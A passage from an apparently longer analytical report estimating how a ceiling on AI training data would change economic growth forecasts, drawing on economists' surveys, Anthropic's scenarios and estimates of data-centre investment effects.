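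A data ceiling would shrink the one-time gain but not eliminate it. The other two reasons would be much weaker, because extra AI workers could only do more of the tasks AI could already do. Once those tasks were cheap and plentiful, another million AI workers would add very little output.

Economists' main objection, which is closely related, is that some tasks hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Jones calls these tasks "weak links" and argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of them. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Making all software free would raise GDP by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Computers are about 100 million times as powerful as in the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed close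 to 2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti simulated how long a growth explosion might take. In one version, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite in about 2060, meaning that growth in the model has no limit. This happens only when the last weak links disappear.

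A ceiling would therefore affect the two versions very differently. The first predicts little extra growth, so a ceiling could not lower its forecast much. In the second, the explosion would not happen if people remained essential to even a few tasks. Those may well be the tasks with the scarcest training data, such as negotiation, skilled physical work and projects with slow results.

Potlogea and Ho reply that economists exaggerate bottlenecks. When they made tasks harder to substitute for one another in GATE, growth usually still became very fast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. But automation in GATE always reaches 100%, so Potlogea and Ho's reply covers only bottlenecks that AI eventually removes. They did not simulate a permanent ceiling.

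A better reply is that a ceiling might not be permanent, because growth would increase the reward for breaking it. In the example with half of all tasks free and an elasticity of 0.5, the wages of people doing the remaining tasks would eventually be about four times as high. Automating an hour of their work would save four times as much, so companies could afford to pay far more for recordings, expert judgements and practice tasks. The automated share would then rise slowly instead of stopping. In Korinek and Suh's model, automating even 2% of the remaining tasks each year would produce growth of 4%, twice the historical rate. This reply is weaker for tasks where money can't speed up the data, such as testing treatments whose results take ten years to appear.

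### What separates high forecasts from low ones

Shenk traces the gap between economists' forecasts to three disagreements. He compares Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% over ten years with Korinek's 18% in a single year and calls this a 25-fold difference, but the annual rates differ about 250-fold.

The first disagreement is about which tasks AI can learn. Acemoglu thinks there is a sharp divide between easy tasks and hard ones. He expects AI to add little in health care, education and the skilled trades, and displaced workers to move into those fields. Korinek thinks difficulty increases gradually, and expects AI to keep learning harder tasks as developers add compute and data. Even if difficulty does increase gradually, a data ceiling would create a limit like the one Acemoglu describes. AI would be unable to learn tasks only slightly harder than those it could already do, because developers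 would have no more data to train it on.

Forecasts also differ on how quickly firms and institutions can absorb AI. The OECD's economists expect regulation, liability and habit to slow adoption, while Goldman Sachs expects firms to overcome these obstacles in pursuit of profit. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. A ceiling on training data matters least to this question, and slow adoption would hide the ceiling's effects for a while.

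Shenk's third question is whether AI can automate innovation. If it can't, AI will give the economy a one-time lift, as electricity and computers did. If it can, the supply of researchers will grow with computing power instead of population. In Shenk's illustration of this case, growth rises from 2% in the first year to 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. A data ceiling would interrupt this path if it meant that people still had to do essential research tasks, such as choosing which problem to work on.

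He also suggests ways to tell which side is right. If Acemoglu is right, copywriters' wages should fall while those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople hold up. If Korinek is right, the gaps between occupations should narrow as AI spreads. For innovation, the sign would be research output that rises with spending on compute rather than with the number of scientists. In May 2026, Shenk judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, though he noted the high forecasts are about later years.

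The wage test can't distinguish a shortage of data from a task that AI can't learn, because nurses' wages would hold up in both cases. A more direct test would be for a company to pay for the missing data by recording thousands of nurses at work and tracking what happened to their patients, then train a model on the results. A large improvement in the model would show that data had been the obstacle, while little or no improvement would support Acemoglu's view.

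## What economists' current forecasts would lose if progress slowed

Most growth forecasts rely on a single assumption about how fast AI will improve, so estimating how much growth would be lost if progress slowed requires changing the inputs and recalculating. Two publications from 2026, a survey of economists and a set of scenarios from Anthropic, make this easier by giving a separate growth figure for each speed of progress.

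### Growth by speed of AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. Most of the economists study AI, technology or economic growth.

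Respondents gave the probability that AI in 2030 would best match each of three scenarios:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, run laboratory systems that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
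- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely firms would use it.

The economists then forecast US growth, both overall and on the assumption that each scenario came true.

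| Scenario | Average probability | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Overall forecast | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The growth figures are medians. For the late 2040s, the AI experts' median in the rapid scenario was 5.3%, higher than the economists', and the median for both groups together was 4%.

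Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of about 2.0% over the next few years, and the economists expect the same if AI progress is slow. The extra half a percentage point in the economists' overall forecast therefore depends on moderate or rapid progress.

### Taking away the rapid scenario

Suppose a data ceiling makes the rapid scenario impossible. The first step is to average the three growth rates for 2025–2029, weighted by their probabilities:

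0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%.

If the rapid scenario's 14% probability is divided between the slow and moderate scenarios in proportion to their own probabilities, the slow scenario rises to 44.9% and the moderate one to 55.1%. Expected annual growth then falls by 0.14 percentage points, to 2.33%. The fall is smaller if all 14% goes to the moderate scenario and larger if it all goes to the slow one.

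| Effect of the ceiling on the probabilities | Growth lost, 2025–2029 (points a year) | Growth lost, 2045–2049 (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All 14% moves to moderate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The 14% is shared in proportion | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| All 14% moves to slow | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Slow progress becomes certain | 0.47 | 0.59 |

A loss of 0.14 percentage points of growth a year would leave the economy about 0.7% smaller than forecast after five years. If the loss continued at about that rate until 2050, the economy would be about 3.5% smaller than forecast, or roughly $1.5 trillion below the $43.7 trillion that the economists' overall forecast implies.

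Averaging medians in this way isn't strictly correct. For example, the AI experts' scenario medians for the late 2040s average 3.7%, but their median overall forecast is 3.0%.

The survey allows a check that uses means instead. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, then calculated how much of the total variance comes from the difference between the rapid scenario and the other two combined. For 2025–2029 that share is 5.1%, and the standard deviation of all the forecasts together is 1.49 points. If p is the probability of the rapid scenario and d is the gap in mean growth between it and the rest, then

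p × (1 − p) × d² = 0.051 × 1.49².

With p at 0.14, the gap, d, is about 0.97 points and the loss, p × d, is again 0.14 points. For the late 2040s, the same method gives a loss of 0.20 points instead of 0.15, probably because means, unlike medians, reflect the small chance of very fast growth.

Forecasters who expect more from AI would have to lower their forecasts by more if progress slowed. Repeating the first calculation with the AI experts' probabilities and medians gives a loss of about 0.3 points a year in the late 2040s, twice the economists' figure.

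In February 2026, a separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main survey. But this panel also expected a smaller gap in growth between the scenarios in the late 2020s, so the higher probability makes less difference than it otherwise would. Removing the rapid scenario lowers the panel's forecast growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year in the late 2020s and 0.2 in the late 2040s.

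The slow scenario only roughly matches a data ceiling. It describes AI in 2030 but does not specify later progress, so the 2.0% forecast for the late 2040s probably includes some improvement after 2030. A ceiling that lasted for decades could therefore reduce growth by more than the last row of the table shows. But models would keep the abilities they already have under a ceiling. AI has improved a good deal since the survey closed, and the best models now often finish programming jobs that take a person a day or more. If a ceiling began now, AI's programming ability would be at or above the slow scenario's level, even if household robots never reached the level that scenario describes for them.

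### Why economists expect so little from strong AI

In the rapid scenario, machines outperform people at most kinds of work, yet the economists think growth in the late 2020s would be only 1.3 percentage points higher than with slow progress. In their written explanations, they most often cite slow adoption, with electricity and personal computers as precedents. They estimate that workers used generative AI in about 3% of working hours in 2024. They expect this share to reach 8% by 2030 with slow progress and 24% with rapid progress.

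The economists also point out that power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build, so AI could become very capable before there was enough hardware to run it throughout the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

Their third reason is that other trends are pulling growth down, including an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Rapid AI progress might also shrink the workforce. The economists expect 55.0% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 59.2% if it is slow. Spread over 25 years, that difference alone would lower annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

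These beliefs make the forecasts insensitive to a data ceiling. If firms in 2030 will be using only a small part of what AI can do, more capable AI would add little to output by then, so a ceiling would cause little loss. The ceiling's effect should grow as adoption catches up, which may be why the estimated losses are somewhat larger for the late 2040s.

The variance calculation supports this. For 2025–2029, about 79% of the variance is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Another 16% comes from disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham's 2025 comparison of published forecasts had concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree mainly about how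 fast AI will improve.

Both could be right about their own evidence. Some of the published forecasts come from people who expect AI to do nearly all work, while few of the surveyed economists gave the rapid scenario much weight. The three scenarios are also broad, so two people who chose the same one may have imagined quite different AI systems, and some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI.

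The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates. If the economists underestimate what strong AI would add to growth, they underestimate the growth lost to a ceiling by the same amount. Their forecasts are therefore good evidence of how much economists would revise their numbers if progress slowed, but weaker evidence of how much the economy would lose.

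### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives a much wider range. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones also worked on the growth models in which AI keeps improving. The paper describes three scenarios for the US economy up to the start of 2030, with modest, substantial and extreme change, and assigns no probabilities to them.

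Without AI, the economy in the model grows by 2.0% a year. AI adds less than half a percentage point in the modest scenario, while growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme one. Those figures cover only the last twelve months before 2030, whereas the survey asked about a five-year average. Averaged over 2025–2029, growth in the model is about 2.3% a year in the modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 8% in the extreme one. The economists' forecast of 3.3% under rapid progress is therefore close to Anthropic's substantial scenario.

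Korinek and colleagues multiply a few inputs to estimate how much AI raises TFP. To a good approximation,

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals labour's share of income multiplied by the share of tasks AI affects, the share of that work done with AI, and the gain per task.

This closely resembles the formula behind the task-based forecasts. In the modest scenario, it gives 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72%. The 0.30 is the natural logarithm of 1.35, which represents a 35% productivity gain on a task.

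The first four rows of the table below show the inputs that differ most between the scenarios. The last row is a new calculation using the model's exact formula. It assumes that the share of tasks AI affects and the gain per task stay at their mid-2026 values while adoption continues as planned.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
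| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when people use AI | 35% to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the past year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP gain from AI | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP gain if AI's abilities stay at their mid-2026 level | – | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

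If AI's abilities stopped improving, the productivity gain would shrink by about a third in the modest scenario, two-thirds in the substantial one and 85% in the extreme one. The scenarios would then differ mostly in how widely people used AI, and even the extreme scenario's gain would be smaller than the substantial scenario's is in the current forecast.

A real data ceiling would probably do less damage than that. The 14% counts only tasks for which people already use Claude often, so it understates what existing models could do. Korinek and colleagues based their values for 2030 on exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which take into account software built around GPT-4. Some of the rise from 14% to 50% could therefore happen without better models, as people find new uses for existing ones.

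Data affects the other inputs less directly. Adoption depends on managers, regulation and cost, though firms would have less reason to adopt AI that had stopped improving. A model has to be reliable before it can replace a worker outright, and reinforcement learning can improve reliability without new human text. The scenarios also differ in how many new tasks arise for people, which has little to do with training data.

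The effect of a ceiling also depends on when it begins. Nearly all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that text will run out in 2028. A ceiling that began then could still affect the results for 2030, but much of the rise in AI's abilities would already have happened.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities, adoption and effect on productivity, and ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth by 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth in 2025–2029, the median answer was 2.4%. The figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that many people who expect capable, widely used AI do not factor this into their growth forecasts, much like the economists.

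### Investment that depends on expected progress

A data ceiling could also reduce output quickly, because companies are already building data centres for the AI they expect to sell in a few years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve attribute the surge in this investment to current and expected demand for AI services. They find that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far. If a ceiling lowered expected demand, investment could fall before any firm noticed a difference in the models it used.

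In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated how much the US economy now depends on this spending by running the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the AI boom. He found that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Data centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, have together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

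News reports had suggested a much larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman, which left out investment in data centres and information technology. The newer estimate also accounts for imports and for the spending that AI investment displaces. Both effects were visible in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%. According to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37% rate, but chip imports rose sharply and housing investment fell.

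Furman expects a reversal to roughly mirror the boom, but happen faster. If a data ceiling wiped out the gains in AI share prices but construction continued, GDP would fall by about 0.3%. If construction ended too, GDP would fall by about 0.6%. That is close to the 0.7% that would be lost over five years without the rapid scenario, but it could happen within a year or two. It would also be easier to recover from, because lower interest rates could revive housing and other investment.

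These estimates may be too low. In *What If?*, which describes the simulations in more detail, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and represents the financial system poorly. A fall in share prices does more damage if lenders lose money and stop lending.

In a January 2026 downside scenario, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI companies' share prices, combined with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned in October 2025 that share prices could fall if AI progress or adoption disappointed. It mentioned bottlenecks in power, data and commodity supplies, but did not estimate the effect on GDP.

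Any of these scenarios could happen without a data ceiling. Investors could also lose confidence because customers paid less than expected, electricity ran short or interest rates rose. The loss of output would be much the same, so forecasters should attribute to a data shortage only the extra chance of a fall in investment that it creates. If a ceiling raised the chance of losing 0.6% of GDP by 20 percentage points, for example, its expected cost through lower investment would be 0.12% of GDP.

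A data ceiling might not reduce investment. Repeating text, rewriting it and running more reinforcement learning all use compute, so a company short of data might want more chips for a while. Data centres also serve existing customers, whose demand could keep growing even if models did not improve. Investment in data centres rose sharply in 2025 despite talk of a "data wall" in late 2024.
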